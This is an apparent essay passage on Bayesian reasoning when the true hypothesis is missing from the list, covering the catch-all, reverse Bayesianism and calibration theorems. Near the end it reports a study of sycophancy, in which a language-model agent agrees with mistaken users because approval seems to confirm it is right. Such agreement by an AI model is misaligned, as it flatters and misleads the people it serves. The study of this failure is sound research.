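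A small reserve limits the damage. If the catch-all in the example above had a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.1, H₁ would end between 0.67 and 0.71 whatever the catch-all's likelihood. But Savage required that people be able to tell themselves "in good faith" that something else is improbable, and the record of missed theories makes that harder in a new field. Even a tiny reserve can end up with most of the probability if the evidence fits every named hypothesis badly. If the food inspector with the five positive strips had given a prior of 0.001 to an unlisted cause that made such a result certain, that cause would have ended with a probability of about 86%.

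Barnard's best argument was about how people use conditional probabilities. He imagined testing two pennies, considering different alternatives for each, and concluding both times that the penny has a one-third probability of being unbiased. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, answered that a third means the same thing in both cases and that he would bet on either at two to one. Barnard replied that this would make sense only if Lindley knew that the alternatives considered included the truth. When someone suggested a conditional bet, Barnard said that people who draw inferences want something more. The statistician Egon Pearson drily suggested that you begin by knowing that the probabilities are conditional, and "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

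The omission rate shows why Barnard had a point. Suppose the list lacks the true hypothesis in 10% of cases like the first penny and 50% of cases like the second. If both conditional probabilities are accurate, the first kind of penny is unbiased in 30% of cases and the second in about 17%. Lindley would state the same confidence for both, and it would be too high each time.

### How much probability to hold back

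The philosopher Abner Shimony, who did much to bring the catch-all into the philosophy of science in a 1970 essay, wanted Bayesian reasoners to be open-minded. His *Vindication* restates the essay's central principle, the "tempering condition", which he credits to the physicist Harold Jeffreys. Under this principle, any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a prior high enough that it could win by the end of an investigation. This sets a rough minimum for the probability reserved for the catch-all, because a hypothesis proposed later has to get its prior from that reserve.

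Salmon reports a further argument of Shimony's. Experience shows that serious scientists sometimes find the right hypothesis, so a serious hypothesis should not start with a probability near zero. But it also shows that science is difficult, so the named hypotheses should start fairly low and the catch-all fairly high. Wenmackers and Romeijn instead read the same essay as advice not to give the catch-all any numerical weight. Someone could consistently think the catch-all's probability is large while declining to put a figure on it, but then the named hypotheses would have no definite probabilities either.

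Shimony recognised that scientists can also reserve too much probability for hypotheses they have not considered. Two researchers who disagree about whether a sample is biased may run a check and find no bias, though some unspecified bias could still remain. Shimony argued that if people let suspicions of this kind undermine every check, scepticism will block inquiry altogether. A scientist who reserved 99% would avoid overconfidence in almost any theory but would be underconfident in the good ones.

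John Earman raised a different difficulty in a 1992 book on Bayesian reasoning. Each new theory's probability has to be "shaved off" from the catch-all, so the catch-all's probability keeps shrinking. If it starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 0.05, the second 0.025 and the tenth about 0.0001. To overtake an old theory still at 0.5, the tenth would have to fit the evidence more than 5,000 times better. Giving each new theory a smaller share would make the catch-all's probability last longer, but it would put the early ones at a disadvantage. However a scientist divides the 0.1, at most ten new theories can start with 0.01 or more.

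That fits the history of science poorly, since the tenth theory of a subject has often been better than the first. After each discovery, a reasoner could move probability from the named theories to the reserve. This would be a sensible response to finding the list incomplete, but it does not follow from Bayes' theorem.

### Comparing only the named theories

Salmon avoids the problem by giving up absolute probabilities. Dividing Bayes' theorem for one named theory by Bayes' theorem for another makes the denominators cancel, and the catch-all disappears:

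P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

In the running example this is 1.25 × 2, or 2.5. Salmon thinks such a ratio is what working scientists need. He agrees with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that scientists never judge a theory in isolation, and abandon an old one only if they have another to replace it. When they decide which of two theories to work with next, it may not matter how probable either one is.

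Salmon's own history of optics shows what a ratio leaves out. By 1831 the wave theory of light had explained far more than the older theory that light consists of particles. The Scottish physicist David Brewster admitted this but thought the wave theory was false. He had discovered that some gases remove very narrow bands of colour from sunlight but let through almost identical colours, and he could not see how waves would do that. Supporters of the particle theory couldn't explain the dark bands either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point", since the bands were connected with problems that later helped to overthrow classical physics. A ratio of the two theories would have heavily favoured waves without showing that both theories might be false.

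Brewster is an imperfect example to follow, however. He doubted the leading theory for a good reason, but he stayed loyal to the particle theory, which faced the same difficulty.

Someone who reports only ratios can still be calibrated in a limited sense. If H₁ is 2.5 times as probable as H₂ and one of the two is true, H₁ has a probability of 0.71. Over many cases with this ratio, H₁ might prove right 71% of the time when the truth is on the list. But the reasoner has not forecast how often the truth will be on the list. Rowbottom similarly argues in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* that a theory's standing relative to its known rivals has no obvious connection with whether it is close to the truth.

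Rowbottom also explains why a theory's absolute probability can collapse without any new experiment. Scientists want evidence to be able to establish a theory that most of them doubted, as when experiment confirmed the wave theory's prediction of a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow. The alternatives to a doubted theory start with most of the probability, so evidence can establish the theory only if the alternatives fit that evidence badly. Say a doubted theory starts at 0.1 and makes the evidence certain, while the evidence has only a 1% chance if the theory is false. The theory rises to 92%. Then somebody thinks of a rival that deserves a prior of 0.3 and also makes the evidence certain. The remaining alternatives, with a combined prior of 0.6, still give the evidence a 1% chance, so the first theory drops to 25%.

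A new rival hypothesis can also change what people think they have observed. In a story of Rowbottom's, archaeologists in 1850 find ancient ruins full of pictures of ducks and decide that the civilisation held ducks sacred. No one has ever seen a rabbit, because a virus wiped out the species in antiquity. Years later, scientists dig up rabbit remains, and a young archaeologist realises that all the pictures could be of rabbits. Until then, the duck theory had seemed to fit the pictures perfectly, so the archaeologists had no reason from the pictures to suspect that their list of hypotheses was incomplete.

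Rowbottom asks what entitles anyone to assume that a well-confirmed theory would keep its high probability if all its serious rivals were known. Someone who can't answer has no grounds for high confidence in the theory. This argument doesn't depend on Stanford's historical record, and it doesn't show that such rivals exist.

Unconceived possibilities can distort ratios too. Rowbottom notes that people often can't tell what a theory predicts until someone has built a workable model from it. Mathematicians, for example, struggled for more than a century to solve Laplace's equations for the tides, even for seas of idealised shape. If nobody has yet found the right model for one of two named theories, its likelihood may look too low, which would make the ratio between them wrong.

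### When a failed search is evidence

Scientists could answer Rowbottom if they had evidence that few serious rivals exist. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue that a long, unsuccessful search for rivals can provide that evidence. They had in mind theories such as string theory. Physicists cannot test it directly with present technology, but some trust it partly because they have found no other theory that meets the same requirements.

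Their conclusion is that the theory is more likely to be empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all observations, past and future. That is weaker than saying it is true. The argument runs through an unknown number, the number of distinct alternatives that fit the existing data and satisfy the field's theoretical constraints. The main assumptions are:

- The more alternatives there are, the less likely scientists are to search and find none.
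- The more alternatives there are, the less likely it is that the theory scientists already have is adequate.
- The harder the problem, the more likely a search is to fail. How hard it is does not depend on the number of alternatives.
- For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would carry no further information about whether the theory is adequate.

The first three can hold in a weak form, where the number of alternatives makes no difference in some cases, as long as it makes a real difference in at least one. Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search for alternatives then raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof works even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain.

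The theorem doesn't determine how large the rise is. A simplified case shows how it depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose there are either no alternatives or many, with equal probability. The theory is adequate with probability 0.8 if there are none and 0.2 if there are many, so it starts at 0.5. If there are none, the search always fails. If there are many, it fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard.

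| Prior chance that the problem is hard | Probability that the theory is adequate after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.53 |

A failed search is good evidence that no alternative exists if scientists would probably have found one, and very weak evidence otherwise. In the middle row, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.63, a larger increase than it gives the theory. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that the strength of the argument depends on each scientist's own estimates. Stanford's cases suggest that thinkers have often failed to find serious alternatives that did exist, which would put many fundamental problems near the bottom row.

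The count also depends on what people treat as one theory. Dawid and colleagues treat two versions that differ only in the value of some quantity as the same theory. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists used long before its confirmation to explain why some particles have mass. Many were confident of the general mechanism because they knew of no alternative, but they didn't particularly trust any one detailed version. A broad claim like this, or like the claim that electrons carry negative charge, can deserve more confidence than any complete theory.

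Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating how many alternatives exist by looking at similar theories in the same research programme. If experiments have repeatedly confirmed such theories, that is some reason to think there are few alternatives to the next one. They admit that this part of their case is informal. This method also depends on a track record, which the first theory in a new field doesn't have.

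### What to believe when a new hypothesis appears

Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for considering a possibility for the first time. Standard Bayesian reasoning has no rule for handling new ideas, so Wenmackers and Romeijn add one in what they call open-minded Bayesianism.

Most of the time, their reasoner works "silently", ignoring the catch-all and treating every probability as conditional on the truth being on the current list. When a new hypothesis appears, the reasoner becomes "vocal" and brings back the catch-all, whose prior and likelihood are symbols for unknown values instead of numbers. The reasoner then splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. It gives the new hypothesis a prior as if it had been there from the start, and works out how well that hypothesis fits the evidence already collected.

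In the running example, a silent reasoner starts with H₁ at 0.56 and H₂ at 0.44, and after the evidence has them at 0.71 and 0.29. Then someone proposes H₃, which gives the evidence a probability of 0.5. If the reasoner gives H₃ a prior of 0.1, the priors of H₁ and H₂ shrink to 0.5 and 0.4. Updating on the old evidence then gives 0.78 for H₃, 0.16 for H₁ and 0.06 for H₂. These figures match the third row of the first table, but the likelihood of 0.5 now comes from a definite hypothesis. They are still conditional, now on the truth being H₁, H₂ or H₃.

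This scheme answers Earman's worry about the shrinking reserve, because a reserve with no definite size can't run out. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their reasoner therefore never states an unconditional probability for any theory. They also leave open when a reasoner should start looking for a new hypothesis. So their rule corrects confidence in the old hypotheses once somebody has thought of H₃, but it doesn't require a reasoner who is still at 0.71 for H₁ to doubt it before then.

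In both steps, H₁ stays 2.5 times as probable as H₂. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named the general principle reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility appears, the old ones may lose probability, but the ratios between them should stay the same. Ordinary Bayesian updating also preserves the ratios between the remaining hypotheses when evidence simply rules one out and the others gain probability.

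The principle gives a sensible answer in de Canson's example of the wrapped book. Suppose the person holding the parcel gives "novel" 0.6 and "poems" 0.4, and then learns that short story collections exist. If they give short stories 0.2, novels drop to 0.48 and poems to 0.32. Novels are still one and a half times as probable as poems, as they should be, because the existence of short stories is no evidence about whether the giver prefers novels to poems.

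The rule causes trouble in other cases, such as an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone staying in a friend's flat hears singing from the shower. The guest thinks the only residents are the landlord and one tenant, Bob, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have the same probability, say 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be a second tenant. If every old ratio stays the same, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable. The guest must then give zero probability to the second tenant being the singer, despite having just recognized the possibility.

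Steele and Stefánsson describe a case in which a new idea changes how well an old hypothesis fits the evidence. You see your partner, who is supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. Suppose, for illustration, that you initially gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and innocent friendship 0.9, and that a secret visit had a 50% chance given an affair and a 1% chance given friendship. Seeing the visit would raise the probability of an affair to 85%, more than five times that of friendship. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that innocent friends would be planning a party, which would make a secret visit certain. The chance of the visit given friendship rises to about 11%, and the probability of an affair drops to 34%, so keeping the old ratio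 between the two hypotheses would greatly overstate the probability of an affair.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the rule should apply only to the narrowest old possibilities. The guest should keep the ratio between Bob and the landlord, and expand "a tenant" to include the newcomer. Likewise, you should keep the ratio between an affair and a visit for the ordinary reasons you had in mind, and count the party as something new. According to de Canson, several philosophers, including Mahtani, think that whether the rule holds depends on how one represents the growth in awareness, though they draw different conclusions. Restricting the rule works in both examples, but only once the reasoner sees which old hypotheses were broader than they had seemed.

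A safer procedure, proposed by the philosopher Michael Strevens and described by Romanovskiy, is for people to keep a record of everything they have learned. When the list of possibilities changes, they assign new priors and work through all the evidence again. This procedure gives the 34% in the party example, where the prior odds between affair and friendship stayed at one to nine and only the likelihood changed. Romanovskiy concludes that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can serve as part of a general method. Someone who has no reason to think that the new idea favours one old hypothesis over another can keep the ratios.

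### In defence of the catch-all

De Canson disagrees with most participants in this debate, who treat the catch-all as defective because nobody knows what it contains. A person can know something useful about a possibility without being able to describe it. If the giver of the wrapped book loves experimental literature, the receiver has good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect the present ones to fail too, with no idea what will replace them.

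De Canson adds that named hypotheses can be just as hard to judge. Someone who has never studied physics may have heard of two rival theories of fundamental physics, but will understand them no better than "neither". Someone who knows nothing about the giver's taste may have no idea how likely novels are compared with poems. If this difficulty were a reason to refuse to assign a probability, people would have to refuse for many ordinary statements too.

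The catch-all is also harder to avoid than its critics suppose. In the standard theory, anyone who gives a probability to "the book is a novel or poems" must also give one to its denial, which is the catch-all. De Canson therefore describes all awareness growth as learning to make finer distinctions. Someone who hears of short stories splits "something else" into "short stories" and a smaller "something else", just as someone who learns about prose poems splits "poems" into two kinds. The person can now tell more possibilities apart, but the total range of possibilities is the same. A critic can avoid the catch-all by making every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses, as Salmon does, but then cannot easily describe a physicist who expects every current theory to fail.

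Romanovskiy accepts that a high reserve may be reasonable for deep scientific theories, where history provides a guide, but doubts that people always have one. Medical historians, for example, still disagree about whether syphilis was native to Europe, arrived from the Americas, or evolved in Europe from an American ancestor. The failures of fundamental physics are little help in judging whether this list is complete. Some Bayesians define a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept, and the philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that people can bet on whether the next theory in a field will be true. Romanovskiy replies that a sensible person might refuse all such bets, and that this refusal may accurately express having no opinion.

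De Canson's examples are convincing about how probable the catch-all is. They do less to show how well it fits a particular piece of evidence, which Bayes' theorem also requires. One suggestion, which Romanovskiy credits to Strevens, is to use the named hypotheses' average likelihood. In the running example this average is 0.015, which would lower the catch-all's probability from 0.100 to 0.097. If the average is weighted by the priors, the catch-all's probability doesn't change however badly the named hypotheses fit, so it could never single out the cases in which the right hypothesis is missing from the list.

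The probability rules do settle how the numbers must fit together. Let r be the probability of a hypothesis given that the truth is on the list, and let c be the probability of the catch-all after the evidence. The absolute probability of the hypothesis is then

p = r(1 − c).

Anyone who states both p and r also commits to a value of c, even if they never thought about the catch-all. A scientist who calculates that H₁ has a probability of 0.714 relative to its rivals, and then reports 70% confidence that it is true, has implicitly put the chance that the list is incomplete at 2%. Reporting 71.4% confidence would put that chance at zero.

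But the same rules allow c to be anything from zero to one, so a scientist who gives the catch-all 2% and another who gives it 60% can both be consistent. To find out which of them is better calibrated, we would need a record of how often lists like theirs have left out the true hypothesis.

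## What theorems say about forecasters whose hypotheses are all false

Nobody has recorded how often the lists of hypotheses behind new theories have left out the truth, but mathematicians can assume that every hypothesis on a list is false and work out what follows. Statisticians call such a list misspecified. A reasoner who applies Bayes' rule to a misspecified list can become almost certain of a false hypothesis, even though they started out certain that they would be well calibrated. Yet a forecaster with no hypotheses can be well calibrated about events that repeat often enough.

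### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), by the statistician Philip Dawid, studies a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. (A different Dawid co-wrote the no-alternatives argument.) The forecaster is coherent, meaning all their probabilities, including those they will give after each possible run of weather, are jointly consistent with the laws of probability.

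We can test the forecaster on any set of days, such as every day with a forecast near 30% or every day that follows a wet one, as long as the choice of a day doesn't depend on that day's weather. Dawid proved that if the set grows without limit, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the share of wet days in it will approach the average forecast for those days.

The proof treats forecasting as a series of fair bets. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the forecast is subtracted from the outcome. With a 30% forecast, the difference is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. These differences average to zero under the forecaster's own probabilities, since 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3. Their running total, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average difference shrinks to zero.

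The forecaster's certainty of being calibrated comes from their own probabilities, which may not match the weather. Dawid shows that forecasts do become calibrated if the true process is among the forecaster's models and the prior covers them all, because belief then settles on the true one. If the truth had a prior of zero, the forecaster is just as certain of being calibrated, but the theorem gives other people no reason to agree.

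Such a forecaster also can't learn from a bad record. Suppose that each day they name a median for tomorrow's highest temperature, a value they think it is equally likely to be above or below. The temperature turns out to be above the median on 80 of 100 days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 is less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster must still attribute this to luck, and adjusting future forecasts to fit the record would break the rules they follow. Dawid thought that people should make the adjustment anyway. He compared a person's probabilities to a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors would use only while it seemed to work. But he admitted that this has no clear logical basis, and that the adjusted forecasts might be no better. He also wondered whether some coherent set of probabilities could incorporate its own record and so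 never be miscalibrated, but Oakes (1985) proved that none exists.

The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable. But he pointed out that the theorem assumes the forecaster has decided in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including meteorological theories that nobody has published yet. Kadane thought that merely listing these possibilities was beyond human ability. Dawid's ideal forecaster therefore never has to react to an idea they had not planned for, which is what causes trouble for real forecasters.

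### Weather that defeats every forecaster

For any fixed rule that turns past weather into forecasts, Bayesian or not, some sequence of weather makes the forecasts badly wrong. Suppose it snows whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, and never otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

Belot (2013) proved in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* that any given forecaster fails to be calibrated on typical weather records, in a topological sense of "typical". He imagines two players who take turns adding a run of days to an endless weather record. The first wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it. On each turn, the second player makes it snow only on days when the forecast is below 50%, and continues until the average error on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days reaches 25 points. The first player can then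 reduce the error, but the second can always raise it again, so it never settles at zero. In topology, a set of records counts as negligibly small if the second player can always keep the record out of it. The records on which the forecaster is calibrated form such a set, so the remaining records, on which it fails, count as typical.

A Bayesian forecaster nevertheless gives the second group a total probability of zero. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that this is a serious fault in Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Someone could sensibly choose the best available method for a hard problem and still think it might fail in the long run, but a Bayesian can't think this about the problems Belot studies. He objects to this restriction and not to the failures themselves, since other methods fail on similar records.

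Failure can be "typical" in Belot's sense without being likely. By the same standard, sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at some value are negligible, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. A 2024 reply, *Pride and Probability*, identifies classes of problems in which reaching the truth is typical even in Belot's sense, though sufficiently complex classes always contain problems in which it isn't. Belot's point about certainty doesn't depend on how common failure is. Every coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated, whatever hypotheses are on the list, so that expectation is no evidence that the list is complete.

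### How belief settles on a false hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about Bayesian reasoning with misspecified models. Under fairly mild conditions, belief concentrates on whichever models in the set are closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a model f and a true process g, it is

D = Σ g(x) ln[g(x)/f(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable the truth makes each outcome than the model does. It is zero only if the two agree.

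Berk's theorem applies even when the closest model is far from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 90% of the time, and that it does so 99% of the time. After ten tosses with five heads, a reasoner who began with even odds favours the 90% hypothesis by about 62,000 to one. More tosses will make the reasoner surer of that hypothesis, although it is badly wrong.

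The result is stranger when two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, again take a fair coin, but the hypotheses are now that its chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. It is easier to follow the logarithm of the odds, which starts at zero and moves up or down by ln 1.5, or 0.405, with each toss:

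log-odds = 0.405 × (heads − tails).

The average step is zero, since heads and tails are equally likely, but random steps still carry the total away from its starting point. After n tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √n. For 1,000 tosses that is about 32, so the log-odds are typically about 13 away from zero. For example, 516 heads and 484 tails, a difference of 32, give odds of about 430,000 to one in favour of 0.6.

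Yang and Zhu calculated how often a moderate conclusion survives. Their figures imply the following:

| Tosses | Runs in which one false hypothesis has a probability above 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

More data therefore makes the problem worse. If the tossing continues, heads and tails will eventually swap the lead, and the reasoner will switch from being nearly certain of one false hypothesis to being nearly certain of the other. This will keep happening, usually after longer and longer waits.

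As with the food inspector's test strips, the evidence suggests that the favoured hypothesis is false. If the chance of heads were 0.6, 1,000 tosses should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15. A result of 516 is more than five standard deviations too low, and a fair coin is about a million times more likely than a 0.6 coin to produce that exact sequence. But Bayes' rule still favours 0.6 over 0.4, because 0.4 fits even worse.

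If one hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth, it eventually gets nearly all the probability, but this can take a long time, and Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is nearer to 0.5 than 0.6 is. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, still had more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of runs. The chance of such a result stayed above 1% for every run length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

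### Wrong hypotheses and good forecasts

The reasoner in the coin example is almost 100% sure of a false hypothesis, so their overconfidence about hypotheses is close to the maximum. Their forecasts of the next toss are much better. They give heads a probability of about 60% or 40% when the true chance is 50%, an error of about ten points.

This error can disappear with other false hypotheses. Dawid describes a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, whatever happened the day before. If the forecaster starts by treating all values of that chance as equally probable, and it has rained on r of n days, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the next day. Suppose 80% of days actually have the same weather as the day before. In the long run it rains on half of all days, so the forecasts settle near 50% and are calibrated, although every hypothesis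 the forecaster considered is false.

The fault appears only if someone separately checks the days after rain, 80% of which are rainy. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid therefore treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it means something is wrong with the forecasts, but a forecaster can pass without understanding the weather.

### Certainty about evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists often get implausibly high probabilities when they apply Bayes' rule to DNA to work out how species are related. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave a reasonable family tree a probability of 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu call uncomfortably high for 739 positions in the DNA. Probabilities of 100% for groups within a tree have since become so common that many biologists report only the lower ones. Some of this certainty must be misplaced,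 because biologists can get conflicting trees for the same species when they change the model of how DNA evolves, or use protein sequences instead of the DNA that encodes them.

Researchers have reproduced the problem by simulating DNA sequences from a "star" tree, in which three species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. They then leave out the star and compare the three trees in which two of the species are more closely related to each other than to the third. The probabilities of these trees vary from one data set to the next, and sometimes a single tree gets strong support. Most biologists would want each tree to get a probability of one third, because the data contain no information in favour of any of them.

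Understating the errors in the data makes this worse. Yang and Zhu imagine an accurate balance whose readings scatter randomly around the true weight, and a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses, that the balance reads too low or that it reads too high. If the reasoner knows how widely the readings scatter, one of the hypotheses gets more than 99% of the probability in about 2% of large data sets. If the reasoner assumes a scatter one third of the real size, this happens in about 44% of them, according to Yang and Zhu's formula. Physicists and doctors make a similar mistake when their error bars omit a source of error.

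Yang and Zhu suggest that near-ties between false models may be a major cause of the excessive certainty about trees. They can't show this for a particular published tree, because nobody knows the true process that produced the DNA. Biologists can still check whether a model fits, as in the horsefly analysis in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*. Most of the estimates were well calibrated in tests on data simulated from the model itself. But trees simulated from the fitted model had slightly different proportions from those inferred from the real data, which showed that the tree model was misspecified. Like Dawid's theorem, the tests on simulated data assume that the model is true.

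### Calibration without a true model

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, if they can choose forecasts partly at random. Weather that depends on the forecast can defeat any rule that doesn't use randomness, but here the weather can depend only on the probability of each forecast being chosen, not on which one is actually chosen.

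Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, outline a proof in the form of a game between the forecaster and nature:

1. The forecaster may use only evenly spaced probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster's loss is the average squared gap between these forecasts and the actual frequencies of rain.
2. Suppose that nature first announces its strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest allowed value, and have a small loss.
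3. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, applies to games like this one, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. It implies that if the forecaster can keep the loss small after hearing nature's strategy, some randomised strategy keeps it equally small without hearing it.

The argument proves that a suitable method exists but doesn't provide one. Mathematicians have since found simple methods. One compares each allowed forecast with how often it rained on the days it was used. It can't have rained on fewer than 0% of the days with a 0% forecast, or on more than 100% of those with a 100% forecast. So there must be either a forecast with no error, which the forecaster can use, or two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. For example, it may have rained on more than 40% of the "40%" days but on fewer than 50% of the "50%" days.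 The forecaster then chooses between 40% and 50% at random. If it rains, a forecast of 40% makes the record worse and one of 50% improves it. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, which depend on the size of the two errors, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

Applied to the fair coin, such a method would soon forecast close to 50%. The Bayesian who considers only 0.4 and 0.6 would keep making forecasts that are ten points off. The method does better because it responds to its past errors, which Dawid's coherent forecaster has to ignore.

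### What the guarantee leaves out

Calibrated forecasts can be useless, like those of the program that always answers "cat". In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) consider a place where it rains every other day. They evaluate forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far the forecasts are from the actual frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast.

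| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who uses 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but much more useful than the one who always gives 50%, who is perfectly calibrated but hasn't noticed the pattern. Anyone who keeps a record can correct the miscalibration. Foster and Hart prove that this can be done while the forecasts are still coming in, by replacing each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score, for any sequence of weather.

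The same correction would help a reasoner whose list of hypotheses is incomplete, because they would learn from their record to lower their stated confidence even if they never learned what was missing. But like reserving a fixed probability for the catch-all, it can't identify the claims for which the list lacks the true hypothesis.

The guarantee also requires many forecasts. Foster and Vohra's proof needs the number of days to be much larger than the cube of the number of steps on the scale, which means far more than 1,000 days for forecasts in tenths. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that the best general bound on the error of randomised methods shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts. These theorems guarantee nothing about a single forecast of an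 unprecedented event.

The forecaster must also learn each outcome before making later forecasts. An expert who makes ten-year forecasts has few chances to adjust, because each outcome takes ten years to learn. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on experts who made such forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to hopeful scenarios, which came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones, which came true 12% of the time.

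Finally, the guarantee covers only outcomes that somebody has defined in advance. A forecaster doesn't need a theory of rain, but does need to know that the question is whether it will rain. The method can't give a probability to a kind of accident that nobody has described. It also can't decide a question that is settled only once, such as whether genes are made of DNA.

Since ignorant forecasters can be calibrated, a good record doesn't prove expertise. Foster and Vohra describe a more general result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and somebody who knows the true probabilities would have, say, a 95% chance of passing. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens. A tester can get around this by comparing several forecasters and checking whether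 each is calibrated on the days when another gave a particular forecast. Another way is to set a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by doing an enormous amount of computation.

### Learning from the closest wrong hypothesis

In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) study how well a learner can predict when the truth lies outside its set of models. The learner's penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its regret is its total penalty minus that of the best model in the set. Under certain conditions, the smallest regret that a learner can guarantee is about the same whether or not the set contains the truth. This regret depends mainly on the set of models rather than on how complicated the world is.

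Leaving out the truth can still do harm, as the coin example shows. Over any number of tosses, a Bayesian who starts with even odds on 0.4 and 0.6 has a total log loss at most ln 2, or about 0.69, above that of the better hypothesis, so the regret is very small. But each hypothesis has on average about 0.02 more log loss per toss than the truth would, which comes to about 20 over 1,000 tosses and continues to grow. Regret doesn't include this excess because it compares the learner only with the better of the two hypotheses. The theorem also concerns the quality of predictions, and a learner with very low regret can still be almost certain of a false hypothesis.

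In the results discussed so far, the data do not depend on what the learner does. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent whose actions determine what it observes. The agent has a set of models of its world, none of them fully right. It adopts the models that best fit its observations, chooses the action that looks best according to those models, and then observes the result. A mistaken belief can therefore lead to an action whose results support that belief.

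Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose an agent's models can't distinguish a user's approval from a correct answer. The agent agrees with users, receives approval, and takes this as a sign that agreeing produces correct answers. The food inspector and the coin-tosser could have noticed that every hypothesis fitted their evidence badly, but this agent may get no such warning, because a wrong model can fit the results of the agent's usual actions perfectly and fail only for actions the agent never tries.

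Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. The theorem applies to a Bayesian learner whose beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models and whose actions eventually become the best ones according to those beliefs. Any behaviour this learner settles into, or keeps returning to, must belong to a set of actions that such beliefs can justify. Xu and colleagues use this result to derive conditions under which sycophancy is stable and others under which the agent alternates between behaviours. They report that tests on six families of language models matched these predictions. The framework is therefore a plausible description of how those models behave, but other kinds of learner could produce the same patterns. The proofs are also about which actions persist, so they don't give the confidence that an agent would state.

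### Reasoners who don't follow Bayes' rule

Some of these results apply to any forecaster, whether a person or a program. No fixed forecasting rule is calibrated for all possible weather, and Sandroni's theorem limits what anyone can learn about a forecaster from a test of fixed length.

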